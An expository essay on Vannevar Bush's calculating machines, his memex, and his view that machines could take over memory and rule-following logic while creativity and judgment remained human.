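# Vannevar Bush on whether machines can extend or replace human thought

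## Bush's career, his computing machines and his distance from digital computers

Vannevar Bush (1890–1974) was an American electrical engineer. He built the leading calculating machines of the 1930s, directed US military research in the Second World War, and wrote for over thirty years about which parts of human thinking a machine could take over. He studied at Tufts College, took a joint doctorate from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1916, joined the MIT faculty in 1919, and rose to vice-president and dean of engineering there. From 1939 to 1955 he was president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organisation. Wiesner (1979) recounts in *Vannevar Bush* that Bush took his plan for a National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) to President Roosevelt in June 1940 and had approval within ten minutes. Bush chaired the committee, which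 placed contracts for weapons research with universities and companies, and then directed the larger office that absorbed it.

Bush assigned memory and logical reasoning to machines and reserved creative thought and judgment for people. Six texts are the most important sources for the details.

| Text | Date | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| "Mechanization and the Record" | 1939 | Probably unpublished at the time; reworked into the next essay |
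| "As We May Think" | 1945 | *Atlantic Monthly*, July; shortened in *Life*, September |
| "Memex II" | 1957–59 | Draft, first printed in 1991 |
| "Science Pauses" | 1965 | Essay |
| "Memex Revisited" | 1967 | In Bush's book *Science Is Not Enough* |
| *Pieces of the Action* | 1970 | Memoir |

Sources disagree about the publication of two of these essays. Monoskop's *Vannevar Bush*, an online bibliography, lists the 1939 essay as an article in *Fortune*. Barnet (2008), in *The Technical Evolution of Vannevar Bush's Memex*, cites it as a typescript among Bush's papers in the Library of Congress, and Wiesner's bibliography has no such article. Wiesner's omission is weak evidence, because his bibliography also leaves out "Science Pauses", but Barnet's archive reference is better evidence than Monoskop's entry, which has no page numbers. For "Memex II", Barnet gives 1959 as the year of original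 publication. Monoskop describes a manuscript dated August 1957 that was first published in 1991, in a volume edited by James Nyce and Paul Kahn, and Barnet quotes the essay from that volume. The 1959 date is probably that of a later draft.

### The differential analyzer

Bush came to computing through electric power. In the 1920s MIT's engineers could write down the equations for a long transmission line much more easily than they could solve them, and in 1925 Bush suggested that a graduate student, Herbert Stewart, build a machine to solve them. Owens's *Vannevar Bush and the Differential Analyzer* traces the work from Stewart's device to the differential analyzer of 1931. The analyzer, a long frame of shafts and gears with six integrators, cost MIT about $25,000. It solved differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rate of change.

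The differential analyzer was an analog machine. It represented numbers by a continuous physical quantity, the rotation of its shafts. A digital machine represents numbers by separate digits and works on them step by step, as a person does with pencil and paper.

The working part was the integrator, in which a small wheel stands on edge on a flat disc that turns about its centre. The wheel is at a distance y from the centre. When the disc turns through a small angle dx, the surface under the wheel moves a distance y dx, and the wheel rolls the same distance if it does not slip. A wheel of radius 1 therefore turns through an angle y dx. If y changes while the disc keeps turning, the wheel's total rotation is the sum of these small angles, which is the integral ∫ y dx.

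To make an integrator solve an equation rather than just integrate, the operator feeds its output back into its input, a step that Bush (1936), in *Instrumental Analysis*, called "back-coupling". In his one-integrator example, the wheel's rotation drives the mechanism that sets the wheel's distance from the centre, so y must equal ∫ y dx at every instant, which means dy/dx = y. The wheel turns faster as it moves outward, which in turn moves it outward faster, so the machine can only trace an exponential curve.

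Two integrators can solve y'' = −y, the equation for a weight bobbing on a spring, in the same way. One shaft, representing x, turns both discs at the same rate. The first wheel sits at distance −y from the centre of its disc, where the minus sign means the opposite side of the centre. Since y'' = −y, the wheel's rotation, ∫ −y dx, is y'. A shaft transmits this rotation to set the distance of the second wheel, which therefore turns by ∫ y' dx, or y. A pair of gears reverses y to −y, which sets the position of the first wheel. This closes the loop, so the parts can move only as the equation allows.

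The operator still has to set the starting values. If y = 0 and y' = 1, the first wheel starts at the centre of its disc, where it does not turn, and the second starts at distance 1, so y begins to grow. As y grows, the first wheel moves out on the negative side and turns backwards, which moves the second wheel in. After a quarter turn of the discs, the second wheel reaches the centre and y peaks at 1, then starts to fall. A pen geared to the y shaft draws a sine curve, with one full wave for each full turn of the discs.

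A digital machine would compute this curve in small steps. With steps of 0.1 in x, it would add 0.1 times y' to y, subtract 0.1 times the old y from y', and repeat. From the same starting values, three rounds give y = 0.299, where the correct value is 0.2955. Smaller steps reduce the error but need more calculations, so the method is only practical if the arithmetic is fast.

The analog machine's limits were mechanical. The wheel of a precise integrator slipped under almost any load, so Bush used a torque amplifier, which worked like a windlass and let one shaft drive another in step with up to 10,000 times the force. People were also part of the apparatus. When an equation contained a measured curve, an operator could stand at a table and crank a pointer along the curve while the machine ran. Setting up a hard problem could take days. Owens reports that one study of cosmic rays in the earth's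 magnetic field occupied five staff members and eighteen students for thirty weeks.

Bush thought that the analyzer gave its users understanding as well as answers. In 1936 he defined his subject as analysis with "devices for supplementing pure reasoning". In his memoir, as Owens quotes it, he described a mechanic who came to understand differential equations by building and running the machine. Though he had no formal grasp of calculus, the mechanic could often show a professor where a problem had gone wrong. The analyzer extended thought in a fairly literal sense, by giving a person something to turn and watch.

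### The Rockefeller analyzer

Bush wanted a faster successor that could switch between problems as a telephone exchange switches between calls. The Rockefeller Foundation gave MIT $10,000 in 1935 for a study and $85,000 in 1936 to build it. The finished machine weighed almost a hundred tons. It contained about 2,000 vacuum tubes (electronic valves), several thousand relays (electrically operated switches) and 150 motors, but it still did its mathematics with wheels and discs.

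The analyzer's integrators gave little trouble, but automatic control was very difficult because the machine had to assign its parts to several problems at once. Owens regards this as a software problem that Bush's team had no experience with. The first demonstration took place on 13 December 1941, two and a half years late. The analyzer was then used during the war for work on firing tables and radar antennas, and Owens judges that it was the most important computer in the United States at the war's end. In March 1950 Samuel Caldwell, who had run the project after Bush left for Washington, told Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation that the analyzer was "essentially obsolete". MIT dismantled it in 1954.

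Digital machines overtook the differential analyzer only when they began to work at electronic speed. Owens points out that the Harvard Mark I and the Bell Laboratories relay machine, both digital, were significantly slower than the analyzer at computing trajectories. Ceruzzi (1983), in *Faster, Faster*, gives the times for one shell trajectory: several hours at least for a person with a desk calculator, about twenty minutes for a differential analyzer, and a minute or two for the electronic machine that John Mauchly of the University of Pennsylvania proposed in 1942. That machine became ENIAC, which first ran in 1945. Money also mattered. After the war the Rockefeller Foundation gave MIT $100,000 to study computer design, while the US Navy allotted $875,000 in 1945–46 alone to Whirlwind, a digital project in another MIT laboratory. MIT repaid the foundation the $50,000 of the grant it had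 already spent.

### The Rapid Arithmetical Machine

Bush knew the case for digital machines early. In the 1936 lecture he observed that arithmetic alone could accomplish a good deal if a machine did it fast enough. Businesses already used punched-card machines for single operations, and clerks carried the cards from one machine to the next. Bush proposed a "master control" that would make this carrying unnecessary. The user would punch the data on a stack of cards and then punch a master card specifying the operations, their order, the numbers they applied to and where each result should go. The machine would do the rest, which Bush thought was "as it should be". He called this a close approach to the "large conception" of Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed a programmable mechanical computer in the 1830s. Bush later made a similar division between the person, who chooses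 the data and procedure, and the machine, which carries the procedure out, when he wrote about thinking in general.

He then started work on an electronic version. Randell (1982), in *From Analytical Engine to Electronic Digital Computer*, reconstructed the project, the Rapid Arithmetical Machine, which historians had forgotten until lawyers dug it up for a lawsuit over the ENIAC patent. Bush apparently set out his ideas in memoranda of 1937 and 1938. Nobody has found them. Randell worked from two reports by W. H. Radford, the engineer on the project, together with some letters and a memorandum by Bush, "Arithmetical Machine", of March 1940. (Randell dates it to the 2nd; History of Information's *Vannevar Bush Initiates Work in Computation with the Differential Analyzer* has the 7th. Nothing hangs on the difference.)

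The design used three perforated tapes. One held the data, with each row giving the inputs for one calculation. A second held constants. The third held the program, with one instruction per row, and the position of a single hole in each field specified which operation to perform or which register to read. The machine would run through the program tape once for every row of data and print the results. Registers and arithmetic were to be fully electronic, with relays for input, output and program control. Bush estimated in 1940 that the machine would multiply two six-digit numbers in about 0.2 seconds.

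Randell found no provision in Bush's machine for conditional branching, which lets a machine choose its next instruction based on a result it has just obtained. Bush's machine could apply a fixed formula to thousands of rows of data, but it could not, for instance, repeat an approximation until the error was small enough. Babbage had seen the importance of conditional branching a century earlier.

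The National Cash Register Company funded the project at first, and the NDRC did later. In October 1938 Bush told Weaver that equipment for arithmetic at "almost unbelievably high rates" already existed, and by February 1941, according to Caldwell's report, the arithmetical machine took up most of the research at MIT's computing centre. Engineers built and demonstrated counters and a storage ring for decimal digits, but they never built the whole machine. Work stopped early in 1942, when Radford's successor, W. P. Overbeck, left to work on the atomic bomb project.

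Randell concludes that by 1939 MIT led the world in the race towards an electronic digital computer. T. H. Flowers, the chief designer of Britain's wartime Colossus machines, agreed after reading the reports in 1979, and had "hardly any doubt" that the work would have led to something like ENIAC. This verdict is persuasive about the design, but MIT's lead in hardware is harder to see. *Military Roots* (Flamm, 1988) notes that two engineers at National Cash Register had a prototype electronic calculator by 1940, and that by the end of that year John Atanasoff at Iowa State College had a nearly complete electronic machine for solving linear equations, though it could not change its sequence of operations.

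### Wiener's proposal and ENIAC

The case against Bush rests largely on two wartime decisions. In 1940 the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener sent him a proposal for a digital machine. *The Wiener Memorandum on the Mechanical Solution of Partial Differential Equations* (Masani, Randell and Saeks, 1987) discusses this proposal. Wiener had earlier suggested an optical calculating device that Bush's colleagues spent several years developing. Partial differential equations involve rates of change in more than one variable, and Bush had conceded in 1936 that the differential analyzer could solve them only indirectly.

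In the introduction to *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener recalled that he had recommended electronic tubes, binary numbers and a machine that ran from data to result without human help, but that the proposal did not have enough priority in the preparations for war. His recollection gives only one side, though not a hostile one. It describes a judgment about timing and does not show that Bush thought digital machines were a mistake. Overbeck's move to the atomic bomb project in 1942 is consistent with such a judgment. The NDRC's funding of MIT's own digital machine fits less well, because it shows that long-range computing work was not ruled out altogether.

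The charge over ENIAC is more serious and has weaker support. MIT Technology Review's *Computing Before Silicon* (2000) states that Bush refused to fund it, but gives no source. The biography on the IEEE Computer Society's *Vannevar E. Bush* page reports only a view that ENIAC's designers put "Diff. Analyzer" in the title of their proposal because they expected opposition from Bush's associates, which is evidence of what the designers feared. Ceruzzi adds that a footnote in the proposal explained "Diff." as "difference", the ordinary arithmetical method.

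The accounts disagree about who received the ENIAC proposal. The IEEE Computer Society says it went to the NDRC. Ceruzzi, who is more precise, says Mauchly, J. Presper Eckert and John Brainerd submitted it to the Army on 9 April 1943 and that approval followed soon after. Flamm supports Ceruzzi's version, writing that the Army turned to a "previously ignored" proposal after the Navy took over the laboratory that had been building the Army's calculator. None of these accounts includes a decision signed by Bush, or one by his advisers that he endorsed, so the claim that he personally turned ENIAC down is unproven, as is any account of his reasons. Ceruzzi records that many engineers doubted whether a computer full of vacuum tubes could run reliably. If Bush's circle objected, this doubt was probably part of the reason.

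### Bush's own account and two readings of it

In *Pieces of the Action*, Bush wrote that he had not invented the computer and "had little to do with that whole development," a passage Randell quotes. Elsewhere in the memoir, as quoted by Barnet, he explained that he stayed away after the war because a new generation had taken over, he could not have caught up with its techniques, and "I did not intend to look foolish." He seems to have been blunter in conversation. He exclaimed "Those damn digital computers!", according to the MIT computer scientist Robert Fano, whose account appears on the IEEE Computer Society's page.

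Randell finds it unlikely that Bush had forgotten the Rapid Arithmetical Machine and suspects him of playing it down on purpose. A simpler possibility is that Bush counted only finished machines, and so could say in good faith that he had little to do with the computer. The Rapid Arithmetical Machine never ran, and Randell himself claims only an indirect influence for it, through Perry Crawford, an MIT student who based his master's research on the project and later helped persuade the Whirlwind team to give up analog methods.

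Barnet reads Bush's whole career differently. In her account, he never left an engineering culture in which a machine physically mirrors its task, as the analyzer mirrors an equation. He "knew little about the emerging field of digital computing", and even the memex, his imagined desk for storing and linking a person's records, copied how he thought human memory worked. Much of this holds up for the years after 1945. Bush built no digital machine, said he had fallen behind, and in "Science Pauses", which Barnet quotes, denied that the brain works by "reducing everything to indices and computation".

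Between 1936 and 1942, Bush knew more about digital computing than Barnet's article suggests. The article never mentions his Rapid Arithmetical Machine, and his 1940 memorandum shows more than a slight knowledge of the subject. Barnet also classes the Comparator, a code-breaking machine Bush designed for the Navy, as analog because it mirrored the operations of searching and associating. But the Comparator counted matching letters, and counting is a digital operation whatever the machine resembles. Barnet uses "analog" to mean both working with continuous quantities and resembling the mind, and evidence that a machine resembles the mind does not establish that it works with continuous quantities.

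Randell's reading also needs qualifying, because the early memoranda are lost and it is hard to say how much of the detailed design was Bush's and how much Radford's. Even while the digital project ran, the big grants for machine building went to the Rockefeller analyzer, which computed with wheels and discs. The documents support the view that Bush understood programmed digital calculation by 1936, sponsored a serious attempt at it, and dropped out when war work took him and his engineers elsewhere. He still paid some attention to the field. "As We May Think" forecast fast electronic arithmetic in 1945, and Wiesner notes that "Memex Revisited" listed the digital computer among the inventions that had made the memex more feasible.

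## Memory and logic: the thinking Bush would give to machines

Bush drafted "Memex II" in the late 1950s. In a passage quoted by Barnet, he named two mental processes that a machine "can do well". One was "memory storage and recollection", the main purpose of the memex. The other was "logical reasoning", which he assigned to computing and analytical machines. He had already made his fullest argument for this view in 1945.

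### Repetitive thought

"For mature thought there is no mechanical substitute," wrote Bush (1945), in *As We May Think*. But he thought that creative thought was very different from "essentially repetitive thought", and that machines could help a great deal with the latter. By "repetitive" he did not mean doing the same thing over and over, since a long proof may never repeat a step. Thought is repetitive in Bush's sense when it "runs along an accepted groove", so that an established rule fixes each step. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

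1. When people reason by an established logical process, the only creative part is choosing the data and the process.
2. After that choice, every step follows a rule.
3. A machine can follow a rule.
4. A machine can therefore do everything after the choice.

Premise 1 is open to doubt, because choosing a method may itself follow rules. Bush spent most of his effort supporting premise 3 with a series of cases, each further from simple arithmetic than the last.

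Bush began with adding a column of figures, a job machines had long done. The operator still had to read the figures and press the keys, and Bush granted that this took "thought of a sort." But engineers had already built devices that used photocells to read typed figures and relay circuits to work out which keys to pull down. These devices were complicated only because of the way people write numbers. Machines can read a pattern of holes in a card much more easily.

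Bush next considered machines for whole computations. Physicists who studied cosmic rays had built vacuum-tube circuits that counted 100,000 electrical pulses a second. Bush forecast that arithmetical machines would also be electrical, run at least 100 times faster than existing ones, and take their instructions from a card or film. This was much like the "master control" of his 1936 lecture, with electronic speed added. The forecast was not bold for July 1945, since ENIAC first ran that year. Bush wrote that the machines would "select their own data", by which he meant that they would fetch the numbers specified in their instructions. A person would already have decided which numbers to use, so the machines would not be making the kind of choice he reserved for people.

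Bush thought arithmetic alone would not take a scientist far. Machines for solving equations already existed, including his differential analyzer, but they were rare because few people had a use for them. He expected "equation transformers" to follow. A solver takes an equation such as dy/dx = y, with a starting value, and produces numbers or a curve. A transformer would rearrange the symbols, for instance by turning y = 2x + 6 into x = (y − 6)/2. Bush believed that a mathematician was defined by a command of symbolic logic "on a high plane" and good judgment about which manipulation to try, rather than by skill at carrying it out. He thought mathematicians could leave the rest to a machine, as drivers leave moving the car to its engine.

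Bush's last case went beyond mathematics. Because logical reasoning follows a set course for a time, he proposed a machine that would use relay circuits for formal logic. The user would put in premises and turn a crank, and the machine would "pass out conclusion after conclusion" with no more slips than an adding machine. He added that people might some day "click off arguments on a machine" as confidently as they entered sales on a cash register.

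### Logic with relays

Bush did not describe the circuits for this machine, but he knew of work that showed how to design them. Claude Shannon showed in his MIT master's thesis, *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits* (1937), that switching circuits obey the same algebra as the logic of propositions, in which every statement is either true or false. In the published version, Shannon (1938) thanked Bush, among others, for "encouragement and criticism".

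Shannon's aim was practical. Telephone exchanges and motor controls needed intricate networks of relays, and his algebra let an engineer find a network that did the same job with fewer contacts. He noted in his thesis that circuits could also represent logical relations. This had produced some interesting results, but he set them aside as "of no importance here". Bush's logic machine would have used circuits this way.

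A relay's "make" contacts close when current flows through its electromagnet, and its "break" contacts open. Suppose that a relay represents the statement P and is on when P is true. Its make contacts then conduct when P is true, and its break contacts conduct when P is false. Two contacts in series, one after the other on the same wire, conduct only if both are closed, so a series connection means "and". Two contacts in parallel, on separate branches, conduct if at least one is closed, so a parallel connection means "or". (Shannon used 1 for an open circuit and read it as "true", which swaps "and" and "or" in his tables but makes no difference to the results.)

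Take the premises "if P then Q" and "P", where P might be "it is raining" and Q "the street is wet". "If P then Q" fails only when P is true and Q is false, so it amounts to "not P, or Q". Its circuit is a break contact of P in parallel with a make contact of Q. The circuit for the premise "P" is a single make contact of P. If an engineer connects these two parts in series with a battery and a lamp, the lamp lights only when both premises are true. The machine then tries every combination:

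| P | Q | Circuit for "if P then Q" | Circuit for "P" | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | conducts | conducts | on |
| true | false | open | conducts | off |
| false | true | conducts | open | off |
| false | false | conducts | open | off |

The lamp lights for one combination only, and Q is true in it. Q therefore follows from the premises.

Algebra gives the same answer without trials. If multiplication stands for a series connection, addition for a parallel one and P′ for "not P", the circuit is P(P′ + Q) = PP′ + PQ. The term PP′ is a path through a make contact and a break contact of the same relay. It can never conduct, so it drops out and leaves PQ. A circuit with two contacts, P and Q in series, would do the same job as the original three.

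Q is one of eight logically distinct statements about P and Q that are true in the surviving case. The others include "P or Q", "if Q then P" and the useless "P or not P". A machine that passed out conclusion after conclusion would produce all eight, and someone would have to pick out the one worth having.

Trying every combination also becomes slow, because each extra statement doubles the number of combinations. Two statements have four combinations and 20 have 1,048,576. At 100,000 trials a second, the speed of the physicists' counters, a machine would need about ten seconds for 20 statements, 127 days for 40 and roughly 365,000 years for 60. These figures apply only to a machine that tries every case, and algebra often shortens the work, as it did here.

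A more basic limit appears once the logic includes "all" and "some", as first-order logic does. A statement about all numbers covers infinitely many cases, so no finite table can list them. In 1936 the American logician Alonzo Church and the British mathematician Alan Turing independently proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every set of premises and every conclusion in first-order logic, whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

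Even given their result, a machine can still produce valid conclusions one after another, as Bush proposed, and it will eventually reach any conclusion that follows. If a conclusion does not follow, the machine may run forever, and there is no general way to tell whether it is worth waiting. Bush's comparison with a cash register fails for logic of this kind, because a cash register always gives a total.

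Bush saw a different obstacle in mathematical symbolism, which he complained "grew like Topsy", without any plan. He wrote that a new symbolism, "probably positional", would have to come before machines could transform equations. By "positional" he meant that the place of a mark would carry its meaning, as it does on a punched card. He treated this as work still to do rather than as a limit in principle. Everyday arguments need even more preparation, because someone has to turn loose sentences into exact premises before the relays can process them.

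### The memex and its trails

Bush's case for machine memory began with libraries, where research was piling up faster than anyone could read it. His example was Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which was lost for a generation because it did not reach the few people who could have built on it. Storing research was easy compared with finding the right page. If microfilm shrank a page a hundredfold in each direction, the page would take up a ten-thousandth of the space, and a million books would fit into one end of a desk.

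Some machines already found records by checking every one. A personnel officer could put a few thousand cards through a sorter and get a list of the employees who lived in Trenton and knew Spanish. The sorter read a few hundred cards a minute, and at 300 a minute, comparing one set of fingerprints with five million on file would take more than eleven days. Bush expected photocells and microfilm to raise the speed to thousands of items a second.

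He had already tried to build such a machine. His Rapid Selector, which MIT began in 1938, was supposed to run coded microfilm past a photocell at 60,000 items a minute. Barnet reports that the film warped at high speed and that the machine was never reliable. According to Micro-Histories' *Memory expanded*, Emanuel Goldberg had taken out an American patent earlier, in 1931, for a way to search microfilm with index codes and electronics, and Bush apparently did not know about it.

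Bush was more concerned with indexing than with speed. In an alphabetical or numerical index, each item has one place unless someone makes duplicates, and a searcher has to know the rules for finding it. To find a related item, the searcher must leave the system and start again. The mind instead "operates by association", Bush wrote, with one item immediately suggesting the next along an "intricate web of trails carried by the cells of the brain".

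The memex, a desk with a keyboard, projection screens and a store of microfilm, was meant to let people record such trails. To start a trail, the owner names it, brings up two items side by side and taps a key. The memex then marks each item with a code word and a pattern of dots that a photocell can read, which gives the index number of the other item. From then on, when either item is on the screen, the owner can press a button to bring up the other. The owner can add more items in the same way and use a lever to run through the whole trail like the pages of a book.

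Bush imagined a memex owner who wants to know why the short Turkish bow outdid the English longbow in the skirmishes of the Crusades. He links an encyclopedia article to a passage in a history, branches off into textbooks on elasticity and adds a page of his own analysis. Years later, a friend remarks on how people resist innovations. The Europeans never adopted the better bow, so the owner calls up his trail of linked pages as an example and gives the friend a copy.

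In this example, the person makes all the associations. The 1945 memex only stores the links, as index numbers. Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", argued in 1972 that Bush "rejected indexing" (quoted in Landow's 1992 review, *From Memex to Hypertext*). Nelson was right about how the owner moves from item to item, but the machinery still relied on an index.

In "Memex II", Bush replaced microfilm with crystals, but the machine would still find items by code. The first part of the code would identify a crystal, the next part a level within it, and the rest the item itself. Bush disliked having to search libraries this way, from class to subclass. The memex could help its owner follow associations without working internally the way Bush thought the brain did.

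Bush did not expect the memex to follow associations as quickly or as flexibly as a person does. But its trails would not fade from disuse, as those in the brain do, so it could "beat the mind decisively" in the permanence and clarity of what it recovered. With the records safe, people could enjoy "the privilege of forgetting" whatever they did not need at the moment. In "Memex II" he asked whether a son could inherit his father's memex and "go on from there".

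### A memex that learns

Bush later wanted the memex to learn, and his model was a mechanical mouse that Shannon had built. "Memex II", as Barnet quotes it, describes how the mouse runs into a wall of its maze, turns, tries again and "eventually muddles its way through". When someone puts it back at the entrance, it reaches the end without a mistake.

Relays under the floor served as the memory, storing for each square of the maze the direction in which the mouse had last left it. On the second run, the mouse followed these directions. It could not go round in circles, because each direction led to a square that it had last left later in its first run. Following the directions therefore always took it closer to the end of that run.

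The learning memex would track which associations its owner made and extend them. In "Memex Revisited", Bush wrote that the owner could then tell it to search for material and build a new trail, which it could do "even when the owner was not there". Trails would strengthen with frequent use and fade with neglect. Bush was giving up part of the permanence he had praised in 1945 so that the memex could have some of the flexibility he had thought was unique to the mind.

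A memex that builds its own trails also complicates Bush's argument about repetitive thought. In his 1945 account, a person selected the data and the machine processed them, but this memex also selects data, at least within its owner's instructions. Bush could have replied that it still follows a rule, as the mouse does. But that would mean selecting data is not always creative, so his premise would need an exception.

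The mouse also had an easier task, because reaching the end of the maze shows that a run has succeeded, while a trail through a library has no such end point. In Barnet's account, the memex rates trails by how often the owner uses them, which doesn't help with a trail that nobody has followed yet.

In "Memex II" Bush went further, suggesting that the machine "remolds the trails of the user's brain" because the owner repeatedly follows the same links and the brain cells reconnect accordingly. His nearest thing to evidence was the mechanic who learned differential equations by building and running the analyzer. He left this claim about the brain out of the 1967 essay.

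The suggestion fits a belief about the brain that Bush had held earlier. In 1944 he told Edward Weeks, the editor of the *Atlantic Monthly*, that much of the activity of brain cells was "closely parallel to the operation of relay circuits". He later denied, in "Science Pauses", that the brain works by indices and computation. The two statements are compatible if he meant that brain cells switch on and off like relays but do not use this switching to look things up by number.

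### "Thinking machines" in the press of 1945

Magazines described Bush's proposals in stronger terms than he did. In the subtitle of its shortened version of the essay, *LIFE* promised a world in which "Man-Made Machines Will Start to Think". A box of predictions printed with Bush's text included a "Thinking machine", the magazine's name for his relay device.

Time was more careful, putting "thinking" in quotation marks and crediting the machine with "limited intellectual capabilities". But it also called the machine a "brain robot" that would do much of the "routine spadework of thinking". It described the memex and the logic machine as a single device that would store facts and organise ideas logically.

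In the *Atlantic* essay, Bush wrote that people could hand repetitive thought over to machines, but he never wrote that a machine thinks. The "we" in his title means people. *LIFE* kept his sentence about mature thought, and one of the headings its editors added, "Simple Repetitive Thought Could Be Done by Machine", was accurate. But in the text that Micro-Histories reproduces, the editors cut several of his qualifications: the sentence that reserved the choice of data and process for creative thinking, the remark that logic can become "enormously difficult", and the call for a new symbolism. As a result, the cash register comes straight after the relay machine, as if no work remained between them.

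Bush's language later moved closer to that of the magazines. By the time of "Memex II" he was writing of "mental processes" that a machine can do, and Barnet lists a 1963 text titled "Man's Thinking Machines" among Bush's papers at MIT.

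## Creativity and judgment: the thinking Bush kept for people

Even when he wrote of "mental processes" in machines, Bush still reserved some kinds of thinking for people. In 1945 he wrote only that no substitute existed for such thinking. He used the word "always" more than ten years later, in "Memex II", but he was writing about art. Readers tend to merge these remarks into one prediction. The Marginalian (2012), a website about books and ideas, described him as stressing that mechanisation "will never be a proper substitute for human judgment and creative thought".

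### From mature thought to art

Bush wrote "For mature thought there is no mechanical substitute" in a passage about how scientists keep records. He had just described a researcher of the future who photographs experiments and dictates notes to a machine that types them. He wrote that "much needs to occur" between collecting observations and adding a result to the common record, and by "mature thought" he apparently meant that work. He was describing the situation in 1945, and he did not say why there was no substitute.

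Bush wrote that there "are, and may be" mechanical aids for repetitive thought, which covers the future as well as the present, but he used only "is" for mature thought. One verb is weak evidence that he expected no change, and elsewhere in the essay he was wary of permanent limits. He thought it would take "a brave man" to predict that picture transmission would always remain as slow and blurry as it was then. He also asked, about electrodes that record brain activity, "who would now place bounds on where such a thing may lead?" Oddly, his firmest limit in 1945 concerned memory, which he was giving to machines. He wrote that people "cannot hope fully to duplicate" the way the mind moves by association.

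Bush defined a mathematician as above all a person of "intuitive judgment in the choice of the manipulative processes he employs", who "should" be able to leave everything else to a machine. He argued that mathematicians needed to hand over the routine work to free their minds if mathematics was to help apply the new knowledge of atoms to chemistry, metallurgy and biology. He did not explain why a machine could not exercise the judgment as well.

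Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 shows what Bush meant by judgment. A person can add them one by one, which takes 99 additions, or notice that 1 and 100 make 101, as do 2 and 99, and so on for 50 pairs, so the answer is 50 × 101 = 5,050. Noticing the pairs takes judgment, but either method is routine once someone has picked it.

The word "intuitive" suggests an argument Bush never spelled out, that a machine needs a rule and nobody can state one for picking a good method, so a person has to pick. This argument holds only until somebody finds such a rule, or until a machine can acquire one that nobody has stated. A machine could also simply try every possible sequence of moves. If each step of a proof allows 20 possible moves, a ten-step proof has 20¹⁰ possible sequences, about ten trillion, and a machine that tried 100,000 a second would get through them in a little over three years.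 A 20-step proof would take it about 33 trillion years. A machine could therefore find the proof without judgment in principle, but judgment makes the search short enough to be practical.

Bush thought that science would not get far on arithmetic alone, and that one "might as well attempt to grasp the game of poker" with nothing but probability. This was a claim of principle about arithmetic, and the comparison with poker was his only support for it. The passage is easy to misread as a defence of human judgment, but Bush went straight on to ask for machines that could handle higher mathematics.

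The comparison is partly fair. In five-card draw, a player with four hearts who swaps the odd card will get a fifth heart 9 times in 47, or about 19% of the time. That figure doesn't help the player decide whether an opponent who raises is bluffing. But other mathematics can help with bluffing. If the pot holds $100, and a player who bets another $100 has either an unbeatable hand or nothing, an opponent who calls risks $100 to win $200. If one bet in three is a bluff, an opponent who always calls will on average win $200 once for every two losses of $100, and so gains nothing over folding. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published a similar analysis of bluffing in their 1944 book on game theory. Poker needed more mathematics than the odds of the cards, which supports the case for better machines.

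"Memex II" makes a much stronger claim. Bush asked how far the machine could accompany "its master" and answered, in a passage Barnet quotes, that it could go as far as the point where the master "becomes an artist, reaching into the unknown with beauty and versatility". He wrote that "this region will always be barred to the machine". This is more likely a forecast than a view that people ought to keep machines out, because Bush was answering a question about how far a machine can go. A forecast for all time needs some principle behind it, and he states none in the passage as Barnet quotes it, though the quotation omits some words just before he says the region is barred. By then, Turing had published a reply to the similar claim that machines cannot originate anything.

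Bush probably meant more than painters and poets by "artist". In *Pieces of the Action* he compared an invention to a poem and wrote that an inventor "invents because he cannot help it", for the quiet fun of it. That fun is a good reason for people to go on inventing, but it would not stop a machine from inventing too. Bush also made invention sound less mysterious in the same book, when he recalled that a useful invention in the wartime laboratories "was bound to appear" from someone once the problem was clear.

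### The brain as a relay circuit

In a November 1944 letter to Weeks, quoted by Barnet, Bush wrote that much brain cell activity resembled the operation of relay circuits and that one could explore the parallel "almost indefinitely". This is hard to reconcile with the view that machines can never create. If the brain creates by means of cells that act like relays, then enough relays, connected in the right way, ought to be able to create as well. Nobody could have built such a circuit in 1944, but that does not rule out building one later.

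Bush could have resolved this difficulty in a few ways. He had written of "a great deal" of brain activity, not all of it, so creation might depend on the rest. He might have thought the brain too intricate for anyone to copy, though that is a practical obstacle, and he had seen many of those overcome. Or he might have believed that creation requires more than brain cells.

His later remarks made the problem worse. In his memoir, as quoted by Barnet, he described his brain as running so fast that "I do not fully recognize that the process is going on". He was writing about association, which he regarded as a kind of mechanical switching. But if a mechanical process can run unnoticed, a feeling of intuition is not evidence that the process behind it is more than mechanical. A mathematician who immediately sees which method to try may be following a rule too quickly to notice it.

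Bush had also moved the boundary between human and machine work before. In 1945 he expected "a new profession of trail blazers", people who would delight in making useful paths through the mass of published work. By 1967 he was describing a memex that could learn, and could build a trail while its owner was away. This gave the machine part of the trail blazers' job, which is a reason to doubt that his limit on machines is permanent.

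The only explanation offered comes from Nyce and Kahn, who edited Bush's memex essays. According to Landow's review, they argue that Bush pulled back from fully identifying man and machine as a way of "defending against materialism", the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. This would fit the idea that creation takes more than brain cells, but it is the editors' interpretation, and the review quotes nothing from Bush to support it. It is also a motive rather than an argument. Someone who hopes that materialism is false still has to show that creation depends on something non-physical, and that no machine could get the same results by other means.

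Bush's late essays also give no argument for his claim that machines cannot create, at least in the passages that Barnet quotes. In "Science Pauses" he denied that the brain works by indices and computation. If he was right, a machine that used only indices and computation would not work as the brain does. That would not rule out a machine that worked by association, which Bush wanted to build, or show that computation can never create. The essay's section "Immortality in a machine" describes how a memex could outlast its owner. The passages from "Memex Revisited" deal with learning and with adapting language to machines. Barnet lists "Man's Thinking Machines", the 1963 paper at MIT, but quotes nothing from it. That paper may contain his reasons, but in the quoted texts Bush asserted the claim without arguing for it.

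Bush also thought machines could influence creative thought. He believed that a machine could "touch those subtle processes of mind", a phrase Barnet quotes from "Memex II", and that long use would reshape the owner's brain. A memex that changes how an artist thinks has some part in what the artist makes. Bush plainly welcomed this influence. He hoped that people who inherited a well-kept memex might become leaders of such intellect and conviction "that the world can be saved from its follies", and he ranked that goal far above conquering disease. People would still make the judgments, but they would have a better memory to draw on.

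### Choosing a method in mathematics

Bush chose mathematics as his example of judgment, so it is a fair test of his view. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. Both systems wrote full proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

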